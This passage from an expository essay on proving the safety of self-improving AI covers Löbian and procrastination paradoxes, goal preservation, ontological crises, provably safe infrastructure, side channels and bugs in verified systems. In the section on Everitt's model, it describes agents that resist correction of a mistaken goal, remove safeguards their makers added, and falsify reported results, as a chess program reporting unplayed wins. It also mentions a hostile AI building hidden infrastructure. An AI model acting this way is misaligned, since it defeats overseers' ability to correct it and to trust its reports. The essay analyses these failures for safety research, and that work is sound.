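The mistake is in line 3. Writing that line as a formal proof in T requires the assumption "if T proves B(n + 2), then B(n + 2) is true". An agent needs the same assumption to rely on a successor that uses the same theory. By Löb's theorem, a theory that contains this assumption proves B(n + 2) whatever the agents do. The checker made no error, but the theory is unsound, so premise P3 of the induction fails.

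ZFC lacks the assumption, so the argument fails. The agent finds no proof that it can safely wait, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Even with a sound theory, the button may never be pressed. Suppose the builders require only that each agent either press the button or hand over to a successor that the checker has proved to meet this same requirement. T can prove this from the successor's code without assuming its own soundness. But every agent in an endless chain can meet the requirement without any of them pressing the button. All the proofs are correct and all the theorems are true, so this matches Nesov's case more closely than the paradox itself does. Induction over generations can show that nothing bad has happened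 yet, but not that something good will eventually happen, because each program can leave it to its successor.

### The procrastination theorem

A result by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong limits what agents can gain from a series of theories, one for each generation. Yudkowsky calls it the Procrastination Theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013). MIRI announced his note as one of seven technical reports in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

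> Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be an infinite sequence of theories that extend PA. If each theory proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models.

A *model* of a theory is a collection of objects for which all the theory's axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model contains those numbers plus objects larger than all of them. We can show that PA has such models by adding a new name, c, and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies those. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, so it has a model, in which c is larger than every ordinary number.

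The theorem has a short argument that uses the button. Suppose agent n reasons in Tₙ and presses the button exactly when Tₙ does not prove B(n + 1). No program could always tell whether such a proof exists, but the argument only requires that a formula of arithmetic can define the rule, and one can.

1. Tₙ proves that either agent n + 1 presses or Tₙ₊₁ proves B(n + 2).
2. Tₙ proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves B(n + 2), then B(n + 2) is true, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound.
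3. So Tₙ proves B(n + 1).
4. This holds for every n, so no agent presses the button. What Tₙ proved is false.
5. PA can check each of these proofs, so it proves that agent 0 does not press, that agent 1 does not press, and so on for every ordinary number. Tₙ proves all this too.

Tₙ therefore proves that some agent presses the button, and also proves of each particular agent that it doesn't. This need not be a contradiction, because no finite number of these facts rules out every agent. But any model of Tₙ must be nonstandard, with an agent who presses the button and whose number is larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. In the real world, no agent ever presses it.

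The argument assumes that a formula of arithmetic can describe the whole series of theories. An AI can hardly avoid meeting this condition, because it has to compute which theory its successor will use.

The theorem doesn't apply to a series, such as Fallenstein's, in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Line 2 then fails, because a consistent theory can prove that somebody will press the button even if nobody ever does. An agent in such a series cannot in general rely on a successor's proof that somebody will press the button, so it finds no proof by this route and presses.

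A series of 1-consistent theories seems to allow more, since each theory can prove that the next is right whenever it proves that a program will eventually stop. If a program can check whether a given agent presses the button, such proofs can also show that an agent will press it. However, a 1-consistent theory proves such a statement only when it is true, so the agents cannot all find a proof and wait. If each agent searches for a limited time, at least one will run out of time and press the button.

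Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes agents that all reason in one formal system but each act on their own criterion. The criteria are in effect all the same, because they depend on quantities with no definite values, though they appear to become stricter from one agent to the next. Weaver suggests thinking of the first quantity as an unspecified very large number. He admits that his system is nonstandard, and he thinks it unlikely that the problem, as currently posed, has a standard solution. The theorem supports him, at least for agents that require full soundness from their successors.

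### The same failure without proofs

Jessica Taylor showed in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, that agents that use probabilities can also put off pressing the button. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. A *reflective* oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle, such as whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. If the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

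That freedom prevents contradictions when agents predict each other. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant give the example of rock-paper-scissors. If both players want to win and can predict each other better than chance, the result is like the liar paradox. If each tries to run the other's program, neither finishes. The paradox goes away if each player chooses each move with probability one third. Reflective oracles let agents reason about such opponents without an infinite loop, although Demski and Garrabrant say that models built on them still have several major limitations.

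In Taylor's version of the button, agent n asks the oracle about the probability that a later agent will press it. Agent n must press the button if that probability is below 1, but may do anything if it is exactly 1.

Let bₙ be the oracle's probability that agent n or a later agent presses. If bₙ were below 1, then bₙ₊₁ would also be below 1, because a press by a later agent counts towards both. But then agent n would have to press, which would make bₙ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bₙ must be 1. The rules then don't require any particular agent to press, so the oracle's answers remain consistent even if no agent ever does, with each bₙ equal to 1 only because bₙ₊₁ is.

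A single agent can also wait forever without relying on anyone's reasoning. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries (2020)* describes an agent that looks after a reservoir. At each step, it can tap the whole reservoir or maintain it for another step. If it believes the future is infinite, it maintains the reservoir forever and never taps it. In another example, the agent starts with $2 and can quit or flip a coin. If heads triples its winnings and tails ends the game with nothing, each flip raises the expected winnings by half, so an agent that maximises expected winnings will never quit. Its chance of still having any money after 20 flips is about one in a million.

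Nesov's AI resembles these agents if more preparation always leads to a better decision. A correct proof that each successor will decide better than its parent would then give the AI a reason to keep building successors.

Demski has since turned from proofs to expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, he sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that looks best from the start and does not revise it as observations arrive. Demski wants assurance that an AI will not be motivated to remove its safeguards, whether by changing its own code or by manipulating people. Such a result could show that the safeguards last, but an agent that does nothing could still satisfy them.

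### Whether the infinite future matters

One reader of Taylor's post doubted that endless buck-passing could happen in real life. The reader noted that paradoxes often arise when agents can wait as long as they like, and suggested that the infinity might be at fault. The reader's best argument for the paradox, credited to Soares, was that a human immediately sees that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal account that misses this fails to capture human reasoning. Taylor agreed that the problem was infinite buck-passing. She considered it important because an endless line of AIs that each trust the next would otherwise be an attractive answer to the tiling problem.

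The doubt is reasonable for the button, but Nesov's objection applies even if the future is finite. An AI that prepares for a million years and then decides well satisfies "it eventually makes a good decision", even if it killed people in the meantime. A liveness property, which guarantees that something eventually happens, is almost worthless in practice without a deadline.

Part of the trouble is that the button's utility function has a jump. Pressing the button is worth 1 whether it happens at step 10 or step one billion, but never pressing it is worth 0. A history whose first press comes at step one billion is identical until then to one with no press. Fallenstein suggested allowing only *continuous* utility functions, under which sufficiently late actions make very little difference, and then trying to prove that agents with reflective oracles behave optimally. Taylor thought such a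 proof was probably possible, but she wasn't sure that people should want a continuous utility function. Continuity implies that, for some time t, a wonderful civilisation that lasts for t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that continues indefinitely, and she asked whether any such t exists.

A weaker condition, called *upper semicontinuity*, avoids her objection. If a series of histories matches some limiting history for longer and longer, the condition allows the limiting history to be better than the others but not suddenly worse. The button fails this test, because later and later presses are all worth 1 while their limit, never pressing it, is worth 0. A goal that assigns 1 if a civilisation lasts for ever and 0 if it ever ends passes. A goal that scores 1 when a property holds and 0 otherwise is upper semicontinuous exactly when the property is a safety property. So if the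 builders adopt this condition, they cannot ask for something to happen "eventually" and must set a deadline.

### Deadlines and counters

With a deadline of step 1,000, the builders can write the rule so that agent 1,000 presses the button if no earlier agent has. Every earlier agent can confirm this by reading the code, without assuming that T is sound. The deadline must be the same for every generation. If the rule instead set it at "within 1,000 steps of starting", each agent could wait 999 steps and then start a successor that has another 1,000 steps.

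A ten-year deadline would force Nesov's AI to decide, but it wouldn't prevent harm during those ten years. The builders would also have to choose the date before anyone knew how long a good decision takes. If the date is too early, the AI may act on a poor understanding of its goal. They could let it shut itself down at the deadline if it isn't ready, which is safer, but then it may never achieve anything.

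A more flexible rule uses a counter that must fall with every delay. An agent that holds the number 50 may wait only if it gives its successor 49 or less, and an agent that holds 0 must press the button. Programmers use the same method to prove that a loop ends. In the discussion of Taylor's post, a commenter compared the paradox to a recursive argument with no base case, where each step depends on the next and none is ever settled. Some agent will eventually press the button if the first agent builds in a relation between agents and successors that, like the falling counter, cannot continue forever.

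The counter can also be a pair of numbers, which lets the agents decide later how long they need. At each delay, an agent must either lower the second number, or lower the first and choose any new value for the second. Starting from (1, 10), the agents have ten delays to study the problem. The next agent can then change the pair to (0, 5,000) if the work seems likely to take that long. Nobody can say in advance how many delays there will be, but the number is always finite, because the first number can fall only once and the second cannot fall forever.

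For Nesov's AI, the counter has to fall during long calculations as well as at replacements. Otherwise a single generation could keep thinking and expanding without ever starting a successor. The flexible version also lets an AI that wants a trillion years choose a number large enough to allow them. The builders would probably want to limit that choice, which would bring back something like a deadline.

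In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses give a stricter solution to an older puzzle. A sender wants a receiver to learn one bit of information, but may skip a round if it believes the receiver would still learn the bit eventually, so it may keep putting off the message. Halpern and Moses resolve this "procrastinator paradox" by having the sender believe that it will never do whatever it doesn't do now. It then sends the bit in every round. This belief works like a counter that starts at zero. It makes the agent press the button immediately, but it would also make Nesov's AI decide before it had done any preparation, even when waiting a day would do no harm and would greatly improve the decision.

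### Discounting later results

If the agents give less weight to later results, they have a reason to press now. Suppose a press at step n is worth 0.99ⁿ. Pressing immediately is then worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99, so no sound theory proves that waiting is at least as good. As Fallenstein and Soares showed, discounting also turns comparisons of long-run utility into "never" statements, which agents using the consistency-only series can trust.

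A chance of failure at each hand-over has much the same effect. If every successor has a 1% chance of breaking down before it presses, agent 0's best choice is to press immediately. A proof checker that made every hand-over perfectly reliable would remove that reason to hurry.

Discounting works less well for Nesov's AI, because delay may bring benefits that grow faster than the discount at first. Suppose the value of the AI's decision is proportional to the amount of matter it has turned into computers, and that it expands in all directions at a steady speed. After t years the value is proportional to t³, before discounting. If the yearly discount factor is γ, the discounted value t³γᵗ is greatest at t = 3/ln(1/γ). The builders can shorten the wait only by caring less about the distant future:

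| Yearly discount | Best time to decide | Weight of a benefit 1,000 years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | After 28 years | Less than 1 in 10⁴⁵ |
| 1% | After about 300 years | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | After about 3,000 years | 37% |
| 0.0001% | After about 3 million years | 99.9% |

No one knows how much additional computing power improves decisions. The gains may level off early, in which case the AI would stop preparing much sooner. But a discount mild enough to give weight to people living a thousand years from now could still permit a very long delay. The discount also doesn't protect people the AI kills while it prepares, unless their deaths count in its utility function.

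### Charging for resources

A penalty on the resources used before acting addresses the expansion more directly. If each step of delay subtracts 0.001, a press at step n is worth 1 − 0.001n, so the agent presses at once. Nesov's AI would keep preparing only while the next improvement in its decision was worth more than the land, energy and time it required. Unlike a discount, this penalty doesn't make future people count for less.

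It is difficult to set the right penalty for the resources the AI uses in planning. If its decision will shape the whole future, the AI may accept the penalty for using every farm on Earth to improve that decision even slightly. If the penalty is very high, the AI will decide in a hurry or find that no action is worth planning. A penalty also permits any harm that brings a large enough benefit, so it cannot replace the requirement that the AI never kill anyone.

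The builders could instead set a fixed limit, such as 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity before the decision. An AI that uses at least one kilowatt-hour a day would then have at most 1,000 days to decide. But a limit on resources is a safety property, and an AI that uses all its electricity and stops without deciding has not violated it. The builders would still need to specify what must happen before the electricity runs out. They would also have to make each generation pass on only what remains, since a billion successors with 1,000 kilowatt-hours each could use a trillion in total.

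## The difference between what is proved and what is wanted

"Never kill anyone" is a requirement about people, but a proof checker works only with formulas, so somebody has to write a formula that stands for the requirement. The proof establishes that formula. How much the proof protects people depends on whether the formula describes the successor's code, its choices or the world it acts in.

### Three meanings of "safe"

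Suppose the makers of a heater controller want a comfortable house. They could require a proof of any of these statements about the successor:

1. Its code still contains the goal function, which scores a temperature by how close it is to 20 degrees.
2. It always picks the setting that, according to its own model of the house, will score highest.
3. The people in the house are comfortable.

A program can contain a goal function and never use it. A heating controller can use its goal function and still leave the house cold. If its thermometer hangs above a radiator, the controller will calculate that the house is at 20 degrees while the bedrooms freeze. And even if every room is at 20 degrees, a blocked flue could be filling them with carbon monoxide, which the goal function doesn't measure.

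In a passage quoted in *Chinese Parent Theorem* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), Yudkowsky explains that a proof of Friendliness "isn't proof of a physically good outcome". It would cover only the AI's own thinking, which takes place inside a processor. The theorem would be something like "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs", plus a clause that the AI preserves this whole property, including the clause itself, when it modifies itself. The invariant in the induction over generations refers to itself in the same way. In 2010 cousin_it claimed more than this, but he assumed that the builders know physics perfectly, which would let a proof extend from the AI's choices to their results.

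Goertzel expected the second kind of statement to be fairly easy to prove if some parts of the AI never change. In his design, a fixed program searches for better versions of the program that chooses actions, and a separate Goal Evaluator scores the futures each version might bring about. He conjectured, but did not finish proving, that such a system would preserve its own design as long as the evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware.

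A commenter first wanted proof that the system would not "wirehead", or tamper with its own measure of success. Goertzel replied that the system could do this only by changing the evaluator or the fixed design, so proving that these stay the same would be enough. Such a proof would address tampering inside the machine, but an AI might also feed false information to an evaluator that works perfectly.

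### When an agent chooses to keep its goal

Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that an AI would want to keep its goal was that it would judge any change by the goal it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this reasoning holds. In their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action at each step and also chooses the utility function it will use at the next step. They compare three ways of valuing the future:

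- A *hedonistic* agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have at the time.
- An *ignorant* agent scores them with its present function, but predicts its later actions as if changing the function had no effect on them.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but takes into account that its later self will act on the new one.

Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it plays one game per step and wins 60% of its games, but would stop trying and win none after the replacement. Suppose also that each game counts for 10% less than the one before. If the program leaves its function alone, the expected value of its wins is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9² + …, which adds up to 6. The three agents compare this with the replacement as follows:

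| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps it |

The realistic agent's 0.6 comes from the game it is playing when it makes the change.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally by its first utility function, every later version of it will too. The proof is another induction:

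1. Suppose the present version acts optimally and is considering a successor that would make a worse choice after some possible observation.
2. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the successor's expected score.
3. The agent could choose the original version instead, which doesn't have the flaw. An optimal agent therefore rejects the flawed successor.
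4. The next version is then optimal as well, and the same argument applies to its own choice of successor.

The agent uses its own judgement, rather than a proof checker, to decide which changes to accept. The theorem assumes that this judgement is perfect, so the agent must always find the best action and know what each change to itself will do. Everitt and colleagues want to relax the second assumption. They also assume that the agent's observations do not depend on its changes to itself, which rules out a rival that reads the agent's code and reacts to it.

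In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gives a similar theorem and explains why it does not apply to real machines. A real agent has limited computing power, so it can only approximate the best action. Its surroundings can also alter it directly, without going through its sensors. Nesov's 2010 objection was about such an agent, one that is slightly worse than optimal and chooses a slightly worse successor.

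Even an ideal realistic agent satisfies only the second meaning of "safe". If its first utility function is wrong, it will resist its makers' attempts to correct it. It may also remove features that lower its expected score, even if its makers added them to help it, such as a habit of trying unfamiliar actions to learn about the world. The chess program could also leave its utility function alone but alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

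### A goal about things that turn out not to exist

The chess program can cheat in this way because its utility function depends on what it observes. To prevent this, Hibbard recommends defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world. But a self-improving AI will probably replace its model eventually, and then the goal may no longer make sense. In 2011, Peter de Blanc named this problem an *ontological crisis*, after the agent's ontology, which is the set of things and states that its model contains.

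For example, an AI might begin with the eighteenth-century theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and with the goal of keeping at least 100 units of caloric in the living room. A successor with modern physics explains heat as the motion of molecules, and its model contains no caloric. Under the old formula, the living room then holds zero units whatever the heater does. Every action scores the same, so the successor has no reason to prefer one to another. Yet the formula's symbols haven't changed, and a sound checker would accept a proof of that.

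The successor needs to translate the goal, and more than one translation fits the old theory. If "caloric" means temperature, the AI will keep the room warm. If it means the total energy of the moving molecules, the AI could fill the room with cold water, which contains far more of this energy than the same volume of warm air. In an ordinary room with a heater, both quantities rise together, so the successor cannot tell from past experience which one the makers meant.

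De Blanc explored ways to choose a translation automatically, by matching states of the old model with states of the new one that behave as similarly as possible. A checker could verify that a translation gives the closest match, but this would not show that the closest match is what people care about. If an AI with the rule "never kill a person" becomes able to run copies of human minds, somebody has to decide whether switching off a copy counts as killing.

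Goertzel thought this was the hard part. The Goal Evaluator has to update the goals as the world changes and people learn more about it, while preserving the spirit of the original goals, which he conceded is very subjective. One of his suggestions was to rely on the combined judgement of humanity. But he expected contact with a superhuman AI to change what people want, so the goals would eventually move in directions nobody could predict.

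If the gate requires successors to keep the formula unchanged, an AI with a better theory of heat will still look for caloric. If the gate allows translations, its designers need a formal test of whether a translation is faithful, and they have to write that test before they know the new theory.

### The dispute over unknown physics

In the 2010 exchange, cousin_it worried that unknown physics could be exactly the kind that would defeat the proof, and Nesov replied that uncertainty is just part of the decision problem. Nesov also said that a Friendly AI must in a sense already know physics perfectly, "with uncertainty parametrized by observations". He seems to have meant that the AI's theory should cover every possibility in advance, and that the AI would use observations to tell which one is true.

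A proof can deal with some uncertainty of this kind. The heater controller may not know how well the walls hold heat, but it can treat this as an unknown number between two limits and prove that its plan is safe for every value in that range. In general, let P be the set of all the versions of physics that the AI's theory allows. The AI then looks for a proof that

for every p in P, action a does no harm if p is the true physics.

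If the true physics is not in P, the theorem implies nothing about the real world, which was cousin_it's worry. Making P larger could fix this, but it can also leave an AI that needs a proof for everything it does unable to choose any action, or even to do nothing. Suppose P includes a world in which a particular sequence of electrical signals destroys the planet, and nobody knows which sequence. The AI then cannot prove that any action is harmless. It can't prove that doing nothing is harmless either, since P may also include a world in which the planet is destroyed unless somebody acts.

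An AI that uses probabilities can give such worlds very little weight and do what looks best, as Nesov proposed, but without the guarantee of a proof. The weights depend on a *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence, and Hibbard points out that the choice of prior is arbitrary. At best, the agent can establish that a statement about the world has a certain probability, given that prior.

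More evidence does not always reduce this dependence. Let H be the hypothesis that today's physics always holds, and let H′ be the hypothesis that it holds until someone builds a certain kind of machine. By Bayes' rule,

(odds of H′ against H after the evidence) = (odds before) × (probability of the evidence under H′ ÷ its probability under H).

Until someone builds the machine, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If the prior odds of H′ are one in a million, they are still one in a million after a trillion observations. An AI could correctly prove from this prior that building the machine is 99.9999% safe, but that figure would come from the prior, not from any test.

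A bad prior, like a bug in the checker, is one fault that all the generations share, so the risk does not multiply with the number of replacements. But the fault may stay hidden through many generations, because later ones are more capable and more likely to build something no one has tried.

Hibbard goes further, arguing that people cannot be certain even of proofs about an AI's internal states, because those states exist in physical hardware and the laws of physics are unsettled. This counts against Yudkowsky's plan to limit the proof to the processor. The problem is much smaller for a processor than for the human body or the weather, though, because engineers design circuits to behave like a simple logical model.

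Hibbard would give up on certainty and try to estimate and reduce the risk. In his design, an AI first learns about the world by watching other, less capable AIs act. Once the estimated error in its model is small enough, its makers have it try various self-improvements to learn their effects. Only then do they let it choose its own actions. Hibbard acknowledges that his proposal is complicated and likely to contain errors.

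### Leaks that a correct program can cause

A program can meet its specification exactly and still do harm that the specification doesn't mention. Chlipala, who proposed verified compilers as a test of safe self-improvement, illustrates this with a company's email server.

The specification requires the mail server to return all of an employee's messages, and nobody else's, when he asks for them. It leaves the order open so that the server can use whichever is fastest. But the server could also choose the order based on what is in the boss's inbox. Every reply would still be correct, but the order would reveal something about the boss's mail. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a single reply could encode any six-digit number.

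The developers could require the server to sort messages by date. But the reply may then take longer when the boss's inbox is full, so the employee can learn something by timing it. If the developers make every reply take the same time, the server may still write to memory at different moments in the two situations. Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine, so a spy's program on the same machine might detect the difference. Security researchers call indirect leaks like these *side channels*.

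The standard defence is a property called *noninterference*, which requires that an outsider observe the same thing in any two situations that differ only in their secrets. Researchers have proved that some compilers and hardware designs have properties of this kind. Each proof depends on a list of what an outsider can observe, such as the contents of replies, their timing and the pattern of memory use. If the list leaves out power consumption, the proof doesn't rule out a leak through it.

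Chlipala suggests giving the program a menu of acceptable behaviours, each of which fixes every detail that matters. The email server might be allowed to sort by date or by sender. It could pick the faster rule, but it would have to choose without using anybody's secrets and then apply the same rule to every reply. He thinks an AI that designs factories might work similarly, with a menu of designs that all respect human rights. Somebody would first have to establish that every design does so, which is much harder than checking that a server sorts by date.

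Gaps between what is proved and what is wanted are especially dangerous when an AI searches through many possible successors. The search can change anything the specification does not mention, and it will do so whenever the change makes a successor faster or its proof easier to find.

Adding "and do no other harm" to a specification cannot close every gap either. In a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, a supporter of verified software argued that developers need to describe only a program's own correct behavior to prove that it withstands attacks, but would have to describe everything else to prove that it never damages anything else. His example was a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered bug in an old database server. A proof that rules this out would need a description of that server, including the bug.

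### The case for proofs about the world

Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless want proofs about what happens in the world, and they want the machines an AI depends on to operate only when given such proofs. *Provably safe systems* starts from *proof-carrying code*, a 1990s idea in which a program comes with a proof that it will meet a specification when run. They would add hardware that runs only programs with such proofs. They also propose *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks that certain formal conditions hold before it lets a device act. Further contracts would control who may change the rules.

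One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses an AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the data centre that runs the AI, the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all four. The AI may write programs and proofs, but not the proof checker.

This arrangement differs from a gate inside a self-improving AI because the checks do not depend on the AI's goals. If a drone won't take off without a valid proof, the check works the same way whether the program requesting takeoff is the first generation or the millionth, and whether or not it has kept its original goal.

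Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that there is no alternative to proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

A property that can't be proved from the axioms fails in some model of them, but that model need not match the real world, so the property may still hold there. For example, if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it cannot prove that a program searching for contradictions in PA will run forever. Yet the program will never find one, because the violation occurs only in a nonstandard model. More often, the proof is missing because the axioms leave out some fact about the system that makes it safe.

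The argument is stronger for a single computer, because it has finitely many states and a complete description of it settles every question about what it can do. But a computer with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states, and the shortest proof of an answer may be too long for anyone to find or store. Engineers can often avoid this problem by designing the system so that a short proof exists.

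David Dalrymple and colleagues put forward a more flexible version in 2024, in a paper called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model

The specification may allow some risk, for example by requiring that the chance of a serious accident in a year stay below one in a million. The strongest kind of verifier produces a formal proof that a checker can confirm. A weaker kind computes the probability with a method whose accuracy improves at a known rate. Dalrymple's 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British government agency ARIA, also aims for a limit on the probability of harm.

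Allowing for probabilities makes the goal more realistic, but Hibbard's point still applies. The verifier calculates the risk inside the world model, but the real risk also depends on how accurate that model is. Tegmark and Omohundro list this among their unsolved problems. Engineers would need to limit the error from treating a physical device as a computation, and work out how much that error could affect the device's behaviour.

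### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in 2024 that nobody should expect strong proofs of this kind in the near future. He wrote that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need very accurate data about the world's initial state. He also noted that no machine operating in the physical world has a guarantee like the ones Tegmark and Omohundro describe, although they would be worth a great deal of money.

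His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that certain bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure only from 50% to about 40%.

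Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter, which breaks down only in extreme conditions, such as near black holes or at energies far above those of chemical reactions. Another participant objected that nobody can use this theory to calculate how most everyday things behave. Engineers rely on separate approximations for friction, fluids and semiconductors, many of them based on experiments. Even if the fundamental theory is complete, a proof about a bridge will depend on the accuracy of these approximations.

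Omohundro also argued that a proof does not have to simulate everything. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, the total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The force on the weight is −kx, so its acceleration is −kx/m. The energy E therefore changes at the rate mv × (−kx/m) + kxv, which is zero. Since neither part of E can be negative, the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. This proof covers all future time without requiring anyone to calculate the weight's position at any particular moment.

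This is a good answer to the claim that a proof must predict every detail, but it depends on finding a quantity as convenient as energy. One participant thought such a quantity very unlikely to exist for a complex mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that an intelligent system's behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but said people can still set limits on it and prove that it stays within them.

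The two sides also discussed the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which killed six people after a container ship lost power and hit a pier. Omohundro saw this as the kind of failure that better design could prevent. A critic asked what level of detail a proof should use, since a proof based on a circuit diagram, where power supplies never fail, is trivial but useless, and one based on basic physics is impossibly complicated. Omohundro answered that no proof can prevent physical failures, but engineers can put accurate limits on how likely they are and how much damage they do.

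Dickson thought such limits would rarely be good enough. A guarantee that a DNA synthesiser will make a dangerous virus no more than 1% of the time is of little use if someone is trying to make it do so. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless might require simulating whole human bodies, each with about 36 trillion cells, over several years.

Omohundro replied that he wanted to prove something much simpler. A synthesiser could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a safety authority. Engineers would then have to prove only that the machine checks signatures correctly and that nobody can bypass the check. This is much more realistic, but it would prove only that the machine makes no unapproved sequences. People would still have to judge whether an approved sequence is harmless.

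Omohundro made the same shift when asked whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. He said his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. The questioner accepted this as a useful addition to work on AI's goals, but pointed out that a hostile AI might build hidden infrastructure of its own. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and said his long-term designs require every AI to operate within a single proven infrastructure.

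Dickson is right about the broadest promises, since nobody can yet write a world model in which "this AI never harms humanity" is a precise statement, let alone prove it. But Omohundro's narrower proposal withstands most of Dickson's objections, because a lock on a dangerous machine can be simple enough to verify. Such locks would limit what a self-improving AI could do if its goal had changed, but would not stop the goal from changing.

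### How much a proof adds

Muehlhauser argued in 2013 that proofs improve safety but do not guarantee it, and Hibbard cites him for the point that nobody can be 100% certain of a proof. The benefit can still be large. Suppose a proof of safety depends on ten assumptions about the checker, the specification and the world, each with a 1% chance of being false. Harm can then occur only if at least one is false, and the chance of that is at most 10%, whether or not the assumptions are independent. The builders can lower this figure by testing the assumptions or replacing the weakest ones, but it doesn't account for any assumption they have overlooked.

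This has happened in cryptography. In 1979, Michael Rabin published a method of encryption in which the receiver chooses two large secret primes and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. To decrypt it, the receiver finds a square root, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. Rabin proved that anyone else who could reliably find these square roots could also factor n, which nobody knows how to do quickly when n is large.

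The proof is correct, but it does not cover an attacker who can get the receiver to decrypt a number. Take n = 77, which is far too small for real use. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23. The number 23 has four square roots in this arithmetic: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The receiver does not know which one the attacker started with. If the receiver returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. The attack succeeds about half the time, so a few attempts are usually enough. It uses the same fact as Rabin's proof, that anyone who can obtain square roots can factor n, and here the receiver supplies them.

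## Hardware and software that the proof assumes

A checker's source code does nothing until a compiler turns it into machine code and a processor runs it. Premise P4 of the induction over generations, that the machine runs each program as the theory describes it, takes all of this for granted. The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right before the theorem applies to the running system. For a checker with a proof about its source code, it includes at least these parts:

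| Part | What the proof leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| The program that passes the statement to the kernel | The kernel may check a correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Compiler | The machine code may accept a proof that the source code would reject |
| Runtime (ready-made code for basic tasks such as managing memory) | It may corrupt the checker's data or return a wrong value |
| Operating system | It may load the wrong file or let another program overwrite the checker |
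| Memory | A stored bit may change before the checker reads it |
| Processor | An instruction may give the wrong result |

Suppose the old heater controller requires a proof that its successor never outputs more than 80. If the program that prepares this statement writes 800 instead, the kernel can correctly accept a proof that doesn't establish the limit of 80. The gate must also start the same file that the theorem describes, not one swapped in after the check.

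A bug in the compiler, the runtime or the operating system is present in every generation, so it adds to the shared risk q, as a bug in the checker's kernel does. Physical errors happen at different times on different machines, so their risks accumulate across generations.

### Bugs where verified code meets other code

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking there. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

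Eleven of the bugs involved the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server was written as if a single read from the network always returned a whole request. It also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Code that a tool had generated from a verified program also crashed. The proof did not cover how much memory that code needed, and the code ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others.

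Two bugs were in specifications. One system was supposed to carry out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification did not require this. The researchers changed seven lines to remove the protection against duplicate requests, and the verifier still accepted the program.

The last three bugs were in the tools around the verifier, and two of them could let an incorrect program pass. One did so when an operating system signal arrived at the wrong moment. A gate should therefore treat a crash, a time-out or a missing answer as a rejection.

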